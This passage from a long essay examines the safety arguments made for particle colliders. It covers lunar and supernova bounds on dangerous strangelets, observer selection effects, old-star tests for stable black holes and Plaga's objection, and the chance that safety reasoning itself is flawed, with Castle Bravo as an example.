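The Moon is therefore a useful test only if some strangelets emerge from collisions moving slowly relative to it. The reviewers thought some would, because they expected any strangelets to appear mainly among the fragments of the two nuclei, and fragments of a nucleus in the lunar soil move slowly relative to the Moon. They assumed that production falls off as a power of the strangelet's speed relative to the struck nucleus, tried powers from 1 to 4, and kept the most pessimistic. On that assumption, a collision on the Moon is about a millionth as likely as one at RHIC to leave a strangelet intact. The reviewers gave four answers because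 it was still unclear which natural collisions to count.

| Collisions counted | Number in the Moon's lifetime | Upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at AGS energy or above | 10²⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC energy or above | 2 × 10²² | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold on iron, at AGS energy or above | 10²³ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC energy or above | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |

A bound of 1 rules out nothing, so the Moon's survival provides the least evidence about the collisions most like RHIC's. The reviewers preferred the first row because they expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies and saw no important difference between iron and gold.

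In the first version of their paper, from October 1999, Jaffe and colleagues wrote that the second and third cases left "a comfortable margin of error". The bounds were then about ten times weaker, and the one for the second case was about 1 in 10,000. The 2015 note in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* offers a possible explanation for why they wrote this. If RHIC were certain to make a dangerous strangelet, about 10,000 would have formed on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so its survival looks like overwhelming evidence of safety. But if RHIC's risk were 1 in 10,000, only one would have formed on the Moon on average, and the Moon would have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving. Its survival therefore rules out a near-certain disaster but is only weak evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000.

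### Collisions in open space

In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, the CERN theorists Dar, De Rújula and Heinz supposed the worst case about speed, that strangelets form only at rest relative to the collision as a whole. All the strangelets made at RHIC would then survive, but none made by cosmic rays hitting the Moon would. The same assumption could explain why earlier accelerators had done no harm. CERN's NA50 experiment had already recorded as many lead collisions as RHIC would make in a century, but it fired its beam at a fixed target.

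The theorists needed natural collisions between two moving nuclei, which occur when cosmic rays meet head-on in interstellar space. If the two nuclei have energies within about 10 per cent of each other and travel in nearly opposite directions, the collision as a whole moves at less than a tenth of the speed of light, and a strangelet made in it could survive. The theorists counted only collisions between nuclei as heavy as lead or gold, at RHIC's energy or above. These happen about 10⁻⁵⁸ times per cubic centimetre per second, or about 10⁻⁴¹ times per cubic centimetre over 10 billion years.

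A slow strangelet would stay near where it formed, since the galaxy's magnetic field would confine it and thin hydrogen would stop it within about 5 million years. It would eventually fall into a new star along with the surrounding gas. The gas in a star like the Sun once filled about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres, so about 10¹⁶ suitable collisions had occurred in it. If each collision has a probability q of making a dangerous strangelet, a typical star would contain about 10¹⁶ × q of them.

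A strangelet inside a star would convert it to strange matter and release about a hundred times the visible and kinetic energy of a supernova. A galaxy of 25 billion stars would lose about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × q stars a year in this way. Astronomers see at most about five supernovae per galaxy per thousand years, and Dar and his co-authors argued that no more than half of these could be an unrecognised new type. That leaves at most 0.0025 a year, so

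q < 0.0025 / (2.5 × 10¹⁶) = 10⁻¹⁹.

Multiplying this by RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives p < 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years, or 1 in 50 million. Critics later restated this figure as expected deaths. The theorists wrote that it was therefore safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* objects that this misreads the bound. A collider whose risk equalled the bound would make an average of one dangerous strangelet in 500 million years, so it would more likely than not have destroyed the Earth by then.

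They also considered a slow conversion, in which the star would brighten instead of exploding. Strange stars would add to the light of their galaxies, and the absence of this extra light gives the same bound. In their most pessimistic version, converting a star takes a hundred times as long as converting the Earth, and the bound weakens to 2 × 10⁻⁶.

The argument gets weaker as accelerators get more powerful, because cosmic rays are rarer at higher energies. Lead nuclei at the LHC would have about 30 times the energy of RHIC's gold, and the theorists calculated that this reduced the margin by a factor of 53,000. On the same assumptions, the upper bound on the risk from ten years of lead collisions at the LHC rises to about 1 in 1,000. They suggested finding a better argument before the LHC started, for instance by justifying the use of iron in place of lead in the calculation, which would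 lower the bound by a factor of about 100 billion.

### How the strangelet bounds could fail

The lunar bound fails if strangelets form only at rest relative to the collision as a whole. The reviewers called this assumption "bizarre", since ordinary particles do not behave that way. But Kent found that the bound can fail without it. If only collisions of gold with gold make dangerous strangelets, the Moon has too little gold for a useful test, however fast the strangelets move. Production at low speeds might also fall off more steeply than the fourth power, and the reviewers gave no reason for stopping at that power.

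The supernova bound depends on a strangelet lasting until a star forms around it, which takes millions of years. A strangelet made at RHIC would need to last only about a ten-millionth of a second to come to rest and start growing. One with a lifetime between these limits could destroy the Earth but would decay before a star formed around it. Jaffe and colleagues thought this assumption about lifetime "less unphysical" than the one about speed, though still contrived.

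Kent added that a strangelet in space, where there is little but hydrogen to absorb, might turn into something harmless, while one that absorbs heavier nuclei on Earth might keep growing. He also suggested that the recoil from a strangelet's own decays might speed it up until a collision broke it. The bound also varies with the cube of the speed at which strangelets begin to break up, so it would be a thousand times weaker if that speed were a hundredth of the speed of light instead of a tenth.

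None of the assumptions about speed and lifetime undermines both bounds by itself. A short-lived strangelet would have as much time to react on the Moon as in a laboratory, and one that formed only at rest relative to the collision would still end up in stars. A dangerous strangelet would have to escape both bounds, for instance by forming only in collisions between gold nuclei and then decaying within a few thousand years. The reviewers still conceded in their revised paper that, on worst-case assumptions, observation alone could not provide a fully satisfactory bound.

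They replied, correctly, that the assumptions that defeat the bounds would not make dangerous strangelets any more likely at RHIC. If strangelets decay after a second, the supernova evidence becomes worthless, but the collider is no more likely to produce one, and the theoretical estimate of 10⁻⁴⁶ per collision is unchanged. However, the reply leaves the safety case dependent entirely on theory, and the bounds were valuable because they were a check on theory. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain that a second argument reduces the chance of error if it is independent of the first. These two are only partly independent. The reviewers called the assumed strangelet speeds bizarre because of what they knew about how heavy-ion collisions make particles, and they relied on the same knowledge to conclude that such collisions make no strangelets. If that conclusion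 were wrong, their predictions of strangelet speeds would deserve less trust too.

The Moon's survival is also not evidence that positively charged strangelets are safe, because they would be harmless there even if they were dangerous elsewhere. The reviewers thought them harmless everywhere, but Kent pointed out that pressure inside the Sun would overcome the electrical repulsion, and a strangelet might start to grow. It could reach the Sun only if someone sent it there, perhaps in a spacecraft built with reused detector parts. The supernova bound covers this case because it concerns strangelets inside stars.

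### What survivors can infer

The argument so far requires that someone could see the effects of a natural disaster, and vacuum decay would leave nobody to see them. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued that many earlier bounds gave "a false sense of security" for this reason. Because only survivors can examine the record, they will always find that they survived, which is called an observer selection effect.

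Imagine a thousand regions of space, each with a planet on which intelligent life takes 4 billion years to appear. If there are no disasters, observers appear in all thousand. If vacuum decay destroys half of the remaining regions every billion years, observers appear in about 60. In both cases every observer looks back on 4 billion years without a disaster, so they cannot tell from this record which case they are in. Tegmark and Bostrom wrote that our survival does not seem to rule out even a decay every 10,000 years in a typical region, since the Earth could have been very lucky. A safe universe contains more observers, so our existence might itself be evidence that the universe is safe. Philosophers disagree about whether this inference is legitimate, and Tegmark and Bostrom did not rely on it.

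The effect weakens every inference from the Earth's survival, including its survival of NA50 and other early experiments. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) applies the same reasoning to natural disasters, and argues that the Earth's geological past is a biased sample for estimating how often they strike habitable planets. The effect also weakens Hut and Rees's bound, which relied on the survival of the region inside our past light cone. Physicists have continued to draw inferences from survival. Ellis and colleagues did so for the LHC in 2008, and ten years later Mack and McNees took the absence of vacuum decay as evidence against some theories with extra dimensions, in which cosmic rays would have made black holes that might trigger the decay.

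The evidence from the Moon may be affected too. Dar and his co-authors expected a runaway conversion to release several MeV per nucleon. At 5 MeV, the Moon would give off about 3.5 × 10³⁷ joules, and about one part in 15,000 of that would reach the Earth. That share is roughly ten times the energy needed to pull the planet apart. Neutrinos would carry some of it through the Earth harmlessly, but a small fraction of the rest would have been enough to leave no one here to observe that the Moon was gone.

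The supernova bound does not have this problem, because astronomers on Earth would survive to see the explosions if strangelets were destroying stars in other galaxies. Tegmark and Bostrom similarly pointed out that planets seen passing in front of other stars have not collapsed, and that many stars have survived for more than 10 billion years, even though a star would capture a stray strangelet or black hole more readily than a planet would. They also noted that a chain reaction spreading more slowly than light would appear in the sky as dark spheres. Vacuum decay is the only one of these disasters that cannot be tested this way, because its light would reach Earth at the same time as the destruction.

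### The date of the Earth's formation

Tegmark and Bostrom therefore considered the date at which survivors' planets formed, which would tend to be earlier if vacuum decay were common. If decay destroys a typical region once every τ years on average, the chance that a region lasts until time t after the Big Bang is e^(−t/τ). When τ is short, few regions last long enough to form planets late, so most observers should live on planets that formed early.

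The Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. To judge whether that is late, Tegmark and Bostrom took an existing estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time, which allowed for the slow build-up of heavy elements and for sterilisation by supernovae and gamma-ray bursts. They multiplied it by e^(−t/τ) and calculated how often an observer would live on a planet that formed as late as ours. If τ is 1 billion years, this factor makes planets formed at 9.1 billion years about 60 times rarer, relative to those formed at 5 billion, than they would be without disasters. Tegmark and Bostrom did not need to know how long intelligence takes to evolve, because that delay reduces the number of observers by the same proportion for every formation date.

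They found that τ exceeds 2.5 billion years with 95 per cent confidence and 1.1 billion years with 99.9 per cent confidence. They then used the RHIC review's claim that natural events would trigger any of these disasters at least 1,000 times as often as an accelerator. Dividing a rate of one per billion years by 1,000 gave an upper bound of 10⁻¹² a year for accelerators.

Kent found that the argument does not work for every kind of disaster. A strangelet or an asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet exists. His *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* showed that, for such disasters, early and late planets have the same chance of surviving long enough to produce observers, so the Earth's formation date is no evidence about how common the disasters are. The factor e^(−t/τ) is right only for something, such as vacuum decay, that would have ruined the region even before the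 planet formed. The extended version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper thanks Kent for finding loopholes in the first version. It uses the formation date for vacuum decay and relies on planets and old stars for the other dangers.

His second objection is to the step to accelerators. On the reviewers' most conservative assumptions about strangelets, natural disasters would be only about 10 times as frequent as artificial ones, rather than 1,000 times, so the bound would be 10⁻¹⁰ a year. Justifying a bound of 10⁻¹² requires a reason to think that the chance of those assumptions being true is much smaller than 10⁻¹², and neither paper gives one.

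The factor of 1,000 is far too cautious for vacuum decay. Hut and Rees's method in effect infers from 10 billion years of survival that decay happens less than about once in that time. Using the formation date instead gives a limit of once in 1.1 billion years. This weakens the bound for RHIC roughly tenfold, from 6 × 10⁻²⁵ to 6 × 10⁻²⁴.

### Did the gap matter?

The selection effect did little to weaken the case against strangelets. It did not affect the supernova bound, and the reviewers said in their revised paper that they did not consider the cosmic-ray evidence central. But the summary of their first version ended by saying that cosmic rays gave "ample reassurance", so readers in 1999 had reason to think that observation alone had settled the matter. The loopholes over speed, gold and lifetime undermined that claim more than the selection effect did.

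The gap was more serious for vacuum decay. The reviewers had admitted that theory gave no unequivocal bound, so they relied on an inference from our own survival. When RHIC started in 2000, this main evidence against the disaster lacked a step that nobody supplied until five years later. Including the step reduced the safety margin by one power of ten out of more than twenty, but the reviewers could not have known that, because they had not noticed the step was missing. Theory has since become more useful here as well. Strumia estimates that a collision would have to produce about a thousand Higgs bosons to trigger vacuum decay, and his argument that this is extremely unlikely does not depend on anyone having survived.

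## Old stars as a test for stable black holes

CERN's first safety review of the LHC, a 2003 study by Blaizot and colleagues, relied on theory to dismiss the danger from black holes. According to Johnson's *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, it concluded that they posed no threat because they would quickly evaporate by Hawking radiation. In 2005 William Unruh and Ralf Schützhold published a speculative model in which that radiation might not occur. Unruh still believed that it did, and in the summary of a 2007 talk he conceded a "shaky derivation" but called the effect "almost certainly right". Johnson argues that Unruh's work nevertheless weakened the 2003 study. In 2007, as journalists and members of the public asked about the collider's safety, CERN's management set up the LHC Safety Assessment Group, which wrote the 2008 review. The group had to consider the possibility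 that a black hole would form and not evaporate.

It also gave new evidence on strangelets. By then RHIC had collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size. Ellis and colleagues reported that one simple thermal model described the particles from both copper and gold collisions, which supported the earlier decision to count iron collisions on the Moon as tests of RHIC. The particles' speeds were also spread at least as widely as the RHIC reviewers had assumed for strangelets. All this evidence concerns known particles, so it helps only if strangelets would form in a similar way.

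The group began its assessment of black holes with the cosmic-ray argument. Cosmic rays that match or exceed the energy of an LHC collision strike each square centimetre of the Earth about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ times a second, which adds up to more than 3 × 10²² impacts in 4.5 billion years. The LHC was expected to produce about 10¹⁷ proton collisions in each of its two largest detectors. The Earth has therefore undergone the equivalent of roughly a hundred thousand LHC programmes, and the Sun about a billion. But this is reassuring only if any black holes produced by the cosmic rays stayed inside the Earth or the Sun.

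### Charged and neutral black holes

The group took its answer from a much longer paper that appeared in the same month, *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008). Michelangelo Mangano belonged to the group, and Steven Giddings had helped to show in 2001 that the LHC might make black holes. They supposed that black holes never evaporate and worked out what would then happen to them.

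Quarks carry electric charge, so most black holes made from them would start out charged. Matter slows fast charged particles in a well-understood way that does not depend on what the particles are made of. The Earth would stop black holes with one unit of charge up to a mass of about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop those well above 100 TeV. Cosmic rays would have left billions of them in both bodies without any visible effect. Other stars like the Sun have also survived, so the argument does not rest only on our own survival.

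But a black hole might lose its charge. A strong electric field can create pairs of particles out of empty space, and a charged black hole would absorb the particle with the opposite charge. This process, the Schwinger mechanism, relies on much the same quantum theory as Hawking radiation, and Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which black holes discharge but never evaporate. However, the discharge takes place outside the black hole's horizon, the surface from which nothing returns, while Hawking radiation involves the horizon itself, so they could not strictly rule out such a theory. They therefore also considered neutral black holes.

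A neutral black hole interacts with matter only through gravity. A 14 TeV black hole made by a cosmic ray would start with at least 7,000 times its rest energy, and it would slow down only by absorbing or deflecting the quarks and gluons in its path. If space had two extra dimensions, the black hole might have to cross 6.5 × 10¹⁵ grams of matter per square centimetre before it stopped. A path through the centre of the Earth contains only 1.1 × 10¹⁰ grams per square centimetre, so the black hole would pass through with almost no loss of speed. The Sun could not stop it either.

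At the LHC, by contrast, some black holes would emerge slowly. Most would exceed the Earth's escape velocity of 11 kilometres a second, because the two colliding quarks or gluons rarely carry equal momentum. But a slow black hole absorbs more matter per kilometre, so the Earth could trap some that started at hundreds or thousands of kilometres a second. For four to seven extra dimensions, Giddings and Mangano estimate that between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 700 would be trapped, depending on mass.

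### How fast a trapped black hole would grow

They made conservative assumptions, taking the fastest growth they could justify in the Earth and the slowest in a star. At first the black hole is far smaller than an atom. It can capture a nucleus only by passing so close that its pull overcomes the electrical forces holding the nucleus in place. Once its reach exceeds the spacing between atoms, matter flows in like a fluid, and its mass M grows at the rate

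dM/dt = π λ ρ v R²,

where ρ is the density of the surrounding matter, v is the speed of sound in it, R is the black hole's reach, and λ is a number between about 3 and 18.

A black hole's reach depends on the extra dimensions, which strengthen gravity only at short distances. Beyond a crossover distance, typically five or six times the size of the dimensions, a small mass has very little pull. Under Newton's law, a black hole whose reach is the size of an atom weighs about 100,000 tonnes but swallows less than a gram a year. With four or more extra dimensions, the crossover distance is about the size of an atom or smaller, so growth almost stops once the reach is atom-sized. With two, the crossover distance is much larger, so strong gravity would carry the black hole quickly past this stage.

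The Sun has about 5 billion years left, so black hole growth that takes longer than that does not matter. The table compares the Earth with the kind of star that tests each case.

| Extra dimensions | Shortest time to consume the Earth | Star used as a test | Longest time to consume the star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 years | White dwarf of about 1 solar mass | Tens of years |
| 2 | Tens of thousands of years | White dwarf of about 1 solar mass | About 1,000 years |
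| 3 | 6 to 80 billion years | White dwarf of at least 1.1 solar masses | 80 million years |
| 4 to 7 | About 100 billion years | Neutron star | About 10 million years |

The first row is an extreme case. A single extra dimension fits what physicists know about gravity only if space is strongly curved, or warped, along it. Even then, a black hole would grow this fast only if the dimension were nearly as large as experiments allow.

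### White dwarfs

With one or two extra dimensions, the case for the Earth's safety depends on the stars. A white dwarf is the burnt-out core of a star, with roughly the mass of the Sun packed into the size of the Earth. A line through the centre of one with exactly the Sun's mass crosses 1.3 × 10¹⁶ grams of matter per square centimetre, twice the amount needed to stop the heaviest black hole with two extra dimensions. With three, stopping the heaviest takes 2.0 × 10¹⁶, and a white dwarf of 1.1 solar masses has 2.1 × 10¹⁶. That margin is smaller than the 10 per cent uncertainty in the star's structure, but a white dwarf of 1.2 solar masses has nearly twice as much matter along the line.

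The test also requires cosmic rays to have made enough black holes, and the number depends on which nuclei the cosmic rays are. An iron nucleus shares its energy among 56 protons and neutrons, so each of them hits with far less energy than a single proton with the same total energy would. If all the highest-energy cosmic rays were protons, they would make between 2 and 10 million black holes of at least 14 TeV on a white dwarf every million years, depending on the number of dimensions. If they were all iron, they would make between 7,000 and 38,000. In 2008, data from the Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina suggested a mixture, and later data from the observatory showed that heavier nuclei become more common above about 2 × 10¹⁸ eV, which the all-iron calculation allows for.

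Some of these black holes would cross only the edge of the star and escape. With three extra dimensions, only about 2 per cent of the cosmic rays arrive steeply enough for the star to stop the black holes they produce. Even so, more than 5,000 black holes would accumulate in 10 million years in the all-iron case, and one is enough to destroy the star. If the collisions also lost half their energy, more than 100 would accumulate in 50 million years.

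Strong magnetic fields make cosmic rays radiate away their energy before they reach a star, so Giddings and Mangano looked for white dwarfs with weak fields. They listed eight, with masses from 0.97 to 1.25 times the Sun's and ages from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years. The oldest, WD2159-754, has a mass of 1.17 Suns by one measurement, but they noted that another method gives a lower figure. The lower figure would matter only if there are three extra dimensions, because only then does the star have to be heavy. In that case, black holes would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth anyway.

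The comparison between the Earth and a white dwarf is more reliable than either growth time alone, because both times come from the same equations and many errors cancel. If black holes grow more slowly than the equations predict, both white dwarfs and the Earth last longer. In the final stage of growth, where Newton's law applies, the Earth lasts about 19,000 times as long as a white dwarf. If a white dwarf has survived for a billion years with such a black hole inside it, the Earth would survive for about 19 trillion years.

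Giddings and Mangano also expressed the result in terms of the crossover distance, which covers warped dimensions. If this distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take billions of years to grow in the Earth. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would have destroyed white dwarfs long before the stars reached their observed ages. The two ranges overlap by more than a factor of ten, so every crossover distance falls in at least one.

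This reasoning fails if something slows a black hole's growth in the star but not in the Earth. The most plausible candidate is radiation from the falling matter, which could push back on the matter behind it and so limit growth (the Eddington limit). Giddings and Mangano found the radiation too weak to have a significant effect, and thought such a limit was more likely in the Earth than in a white dwarf.

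### Neutron stars

Neutron stars are far denser than white dwarfs, with more than the Sun's mass inside a radius of about 10 kilometres, and could stop even the black holes that would pass through a white dwarf. But their magnetic fields are so strong that most cosmic-ray protons would reach the surface with barely more than the energy of an LHC collision. Giddings and Mangano therefore considered neutron stars that orbit close to another star. Cosmic rays strike the companion, and a neutral black hole made there can travel into the neutron star, unaffected by the magnetic field.

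Over a billion years, the neutron star in such a pair gets the equivalent of at least 2 million years of full exposure. If a tenth of the cosmic rays were protons, about ten black holes of 14 TeV would have hit it, but with a much smaller share of protons the number could fall below one. High-energy neutrinos would make thousands of black holes per million years, but nobody had detected neutrinos of the required energy, so Giddings and Mangano did not treat this argument as certain. The neutron-star evidence is therefore less secure than the evidence from white dwarfs, but it matters most if there are four or more extra dimensions, in which case black holes in the Earth would grow too slowly to do harm.

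### Plaga's objection

Giddings and Mangano had considered black holes that vanish at once and black holes that last forever. In August 2008, a month before the LHC started, *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (Plaga, 2008) described one in between. Plaga used a theory by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms in which a light black hole radiates very weakly, then more strongly as its mass grows. In his example, which has one warped extra dimension, a trapped black hole reaches about a kilogram within a few thousandths of a second. It then radiates 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, the energy of a 12-megaton bomb every second, and the pressure of this radiation slows the inflow of matter until the black hole takes in only as much energy as it gives off.

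Such a black hole would stop growing but would heat the Earth from within at 1,300 times the natural rate. In a white dwarf, it would add only about a ten-thousandth of the heat that the star already loses. The star would therefore survive a black hole that the Earth would not, so the existence of old white dwarfs would not rule out this danger.

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, replied that Plaga's figure for the radiated power was too high by a factor of 10²³. In the usual theory, a black hole's radiation depends on its radius. One with the radius in Plaga's example, a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, would give off about a tenth of a microwatt. They traced his figure to a formula that assumes the ordinary relation between mass and radius, under which a black hole of that mass would be far smaller and hotter. The result was far more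 radiation than the usual theory predicts, although Plaga's scenario assumed less. If the radiation really was weaker than usual, they added, it would be too weak to hold back the matter in a white dwarf, and the evidence from old stars would still apply.

Plaga answered in a revised version that he had deliberately used a different theory from theirs. In 2009 Casadio, Harms and a colleague applied his theory and argued against catastrophic growth. Their result assumed that the suppression of the radiation ends at a mass below 10,000 kilograms. Plaga calculated that growth becomes catastrophic if that mass is above about 13,000 kilograms, and that gravity measurements still allowed such values.

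Giddings and Mangano had the stronger argument about radiated power. Plaga calculated the strength of the radiation with the ordinary four-dimensional formula, and he admitted that it was unclear whether that formula applies to black holes of the size in his example. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) raise a more general objection in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*. They argue that once a black hole is heavy enough for the usual theory to apply, Hawking radiation begins and removes mass faster than the black hole can gain it. But both replies rest on theory, and the star argument was meant to avoid relying on theories of evaporation.

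The reply did not answer Plaga's other objection. Giddings and Mangano had assumed that every black hole has at least three times the mass at which gravity becomes strong, because their formulas are reliable only there. Plaga wrote that lighter ones might interact less and pass through white dwarfs. Judging by the formulas, the assumption matters. With two extra dimensions, stopping a black hole of a given mass takes about 19 times as much matter if that mass is right at the threshold for strong gravity than if it is three times the threshold. A black hole right at the threshold would barely stop in a white dwarf of the Sun's mass at 7 TeV, and at 14 TeV it would pass through all eight stars on the list. But the LHC could almost never put the full energy of two protons into one black hole, and Giddings and Mangano expected the Earth to trap fewer than one black hole above 7 TeV during the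 collider's lifetime.

As precautions, Plaga also suggested raising the collision energy in steps of about a factor of two, watching for long-lived black holes, and stopping the machine at once if one appeared. CERN began at half the design energy anyway, because of technical problems.

### Three arguments in sequence

After 2008, the case for safety no longer depended only on black holes evaporating. If they do not evaporate, they should keep their charge and stop harmlessly in the Earth or the Sun. If they lose their charge, they either grow too slowly to matter or would have destroyed old stars that still exist. Ord and colleagues encourage people who make safety arguments to include fallback arguments like these.

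As an invented example, suppose a physicist gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that black holes fail to evaporate, a 1 in 100 chance that they would then lose their charge, and a 1 in 100 chance that the argument from growth and stars would then fail too. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 10 million chance that all three arguments fail. But the physicist has to estimate the second and third chances assuming that the earlier arguments have already failed.

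That supposition strengthens the argument from charge. Whatever prevented Hawking radiation would probably also keep the black hole from losing its charge, since both processes rely on similar physics. But it weakens the argument from stars, because physicists who had been wrong about evaporation would have reason to doubt their other beliefs about tiny black holes. If the last probability rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, the total becomes 1 in a million.

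Giddings and Mangano limited this dependence by calculating a black hole's growth from its pull at distances much larger than the black hole, where well-tested physics applies. They could not do the same for the rate at which cosmic rays make black holes or the distance a black hole travels before stopping, because both depend on the black hole's size. An error about that size could undermine the evidence from white dwarfs and neutron stars at the same time.

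The arguments also came from a small group of people. Plaga pointed out that the safety group's conclusions on black holes rested entirely on the paper by Giddings and Mangano, so the two documents of June 2008 amount to one analysis. Benjamin Koch, Marcus Bleicher and Horst Stöcker reached the same conclusion in a separate paper, but by similar reasoning. Johnson notes that CERN never presented the 2008 group as independent. In 2010 one of the group's members, John Ellis, told *Physics World* that the safety reviews had no scientific motivation and called them a "foregone conclusion". Reviewers who are sure of the answer are less likely to find a flaw that all their arguments share, though Ellis's confidence does not make the calculations wrong.

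### A more powerful collider

CERN's proposed Future Circular Collider could reach 100 TeV, about seven times the LHC's design energy. Sokolov and Pshirkov repeated the analysis for a 100 TeV collider. To match such a collision, a cosmic-ray proton needs about 5 × 10¹⁸ eV, some 50 times as much as for the LHC. An iron nucleus would need 3 × 10²⁰ eV, at the top of the range astronomers have observed. In white dwarfs, even iron cosmic rays would have made thousands of the heaviest black holes the LHC might produce, but almost none of the heaviest that a 100 TeV collider might produce. The safety argument for the new machine would therefore depend much more on how many of the highest-energy cosmic rays are protons.

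Sokolov and Pshirkov concentrated on two extra dimensions. With more than two, black holes would take longer to grow in the Earth than the solar system will last, and with only one, fast growth requires extreme fine-tuning. With two, growth could take as little as 100,000 to a million years. They also corrected the method for counting trapped black holes. Giddings and Mangano had assumed that every black hole had the lowest possible mass. According to the new calculation, using that assumption would leave out between a third and a half of the black holes the Earth would trap.

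They ruled out stable charged black holes at 100 TeV and derived new limits on neutral ones from white dwarfs and neutron stars. A neutron star could still stop practically any neutral black hole that cosmic rays make, but some of the most energetic would pass through even a white dwarf of 1.2 solar masses.

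## The record of error: how often are safety arguments wrong?

The arguments about nitrogen, strangelets and black holes all conclude that, if the reasoning is right, the danger is nil or extremely small. Anyone deciding whether to go ahead also has to allow for the chance that the reasoning is wrong. Ord and colleagues worked out how much difference this makes, using the LHC as their main example.

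### The central formula

Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. If the catastrophe happens, the argument was either sound or unsound, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. Writing P(X|A) for the probability of X if A is true, this gives

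P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Physicists calculate a risk figure on the assumption that their argument holds, so the figure they publish is P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. They can add a fallback in case one part fails, but they cannot fully account, within the argument, for the chance that the argument itself is wrong.

Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues assume a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The formula then gives

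P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or just over one in a million. The risk is a thousand times the reported figure, and 99.9 per cent of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. A more reassuring calculation would hardly help. Even if the physicists had concluded that the catastrophe was impossible, as Bethe did for the atmosphere, P(X|A) would be zero and the total would still be one in a million. Nor would more conservative assumptions, if the flaw is something the argument leaves out.

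The size of the correction depends heavily on P(X|not A), which was assumed in this example. If that probability is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total is about two in a billion, only twice the reported figure.

### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide argument failure into three kinds. To estimate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer starts from a theory, such as Newton's account of gravity. The astronomer then builds a model, which includes the positions, speeds and masses of certain bodies and leaves out others, and finally does the calculation. The theory and the model need only be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's theory is adequate for most asteroids but not for the electrons in an atom. If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation, then

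P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

The last term stands alone because people can do their sums correctly whether or not the theory is right.

A calculation error destroyed the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999. Lockheed Martin's software supplied figures in imperial units to NASA software written for metric ones. Some calculation errors appear only in extreme conditions. A search routine in Java's standard library had been in use for nine years before anyone found that it failed on very long lists.

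Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth is their example of a failed theory. Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat out of the ground that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. It is about 4.5 billion years old. Nobody then knew about radioactive decay, which heats the Earth from within. But in 1895 the engineer John Perry, once Kelvin's assistant, pointed out that the Earth could be far older if heat moved through its deep interior more easily than Kelvin supposed. This turned out to matter more than radioactivity, so Kelvin's mistake was largely in his model. People often misidentify the cause of a famous error, as they did with the Castle Bravo test, the standard example of a failed model.

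### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the bomb's designers predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons. It released 15, the largest yield of any American test.

The bomb used a new fuel containing two isotopes of lithium. When a neutron strikes lithium-6, it produces tritium, which fuses readily with deuterium. Lithium-7, which is much more common in nature, produces tritium only when a fast neutron strikes it. The neutron splits it into tritium, an alpha particle and a slower neutron, which can then make more tritium from lithium-6. In the usual account, given on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the designers assumed that only lithium-6 would react. Ord and colleagues write that lithium-7 contributed most of the energy.

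Physicists did know little about this reaction. One of the first published measurements appeared on the day of the test and put the cross section for one way of making tritium at 0.05 barns. By July, a Los Alamos report estimated 0.325 barns for tritium production, close to the modern value of 0.302. But *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick 2024) calls the usual explanation of the yield false. Calculations with modern Los Alamos codes show that lithium-7 did not contribute very significantly to Bravo's yield, and a colleague at Livermore got similar results with that laboratory's codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other fault in the calculations made before the test, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme conditions, and say the real reason may never be fully understood. It is therefore uncertain whether the yield error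 came from the model or the calculation.

The high yield was also not the main reason people were harmed. In *Castle Bravo*, an official history, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) report that the scientists running the test asked the designers for an upper limit on the yield and received one on 18 February. It was about as high as the actual yield. The designers did not expect a yield that high but said safety plans should allow for it. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had already told planners to use an even larger figure when setting aircraft distances.

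The more harmful mistake was in predicting the fallout. In 1952 the United States exploded a 10.4-megaton device called Mike, and scientists could account for only about 5 per cent of its radioactive debris. Many concluded that the rest had stayed in the stratosphere, where it would spread out and decay before it came down. The planners of Bravo therefore assumed that dangerous fallout would come only from a column 15 miles wide that stopped at the base of the stratosphere.

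The forecasters knew they had little data on large explosions at ground level, so they added three conservative assumptions. They counted fallout for 12 hours instead of 6, included particles down to 0.07 millimetres across instead of 0.1, and widened the danger zone by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10. Even with these margins, the forecast showed that the inhabited islands would be safe.

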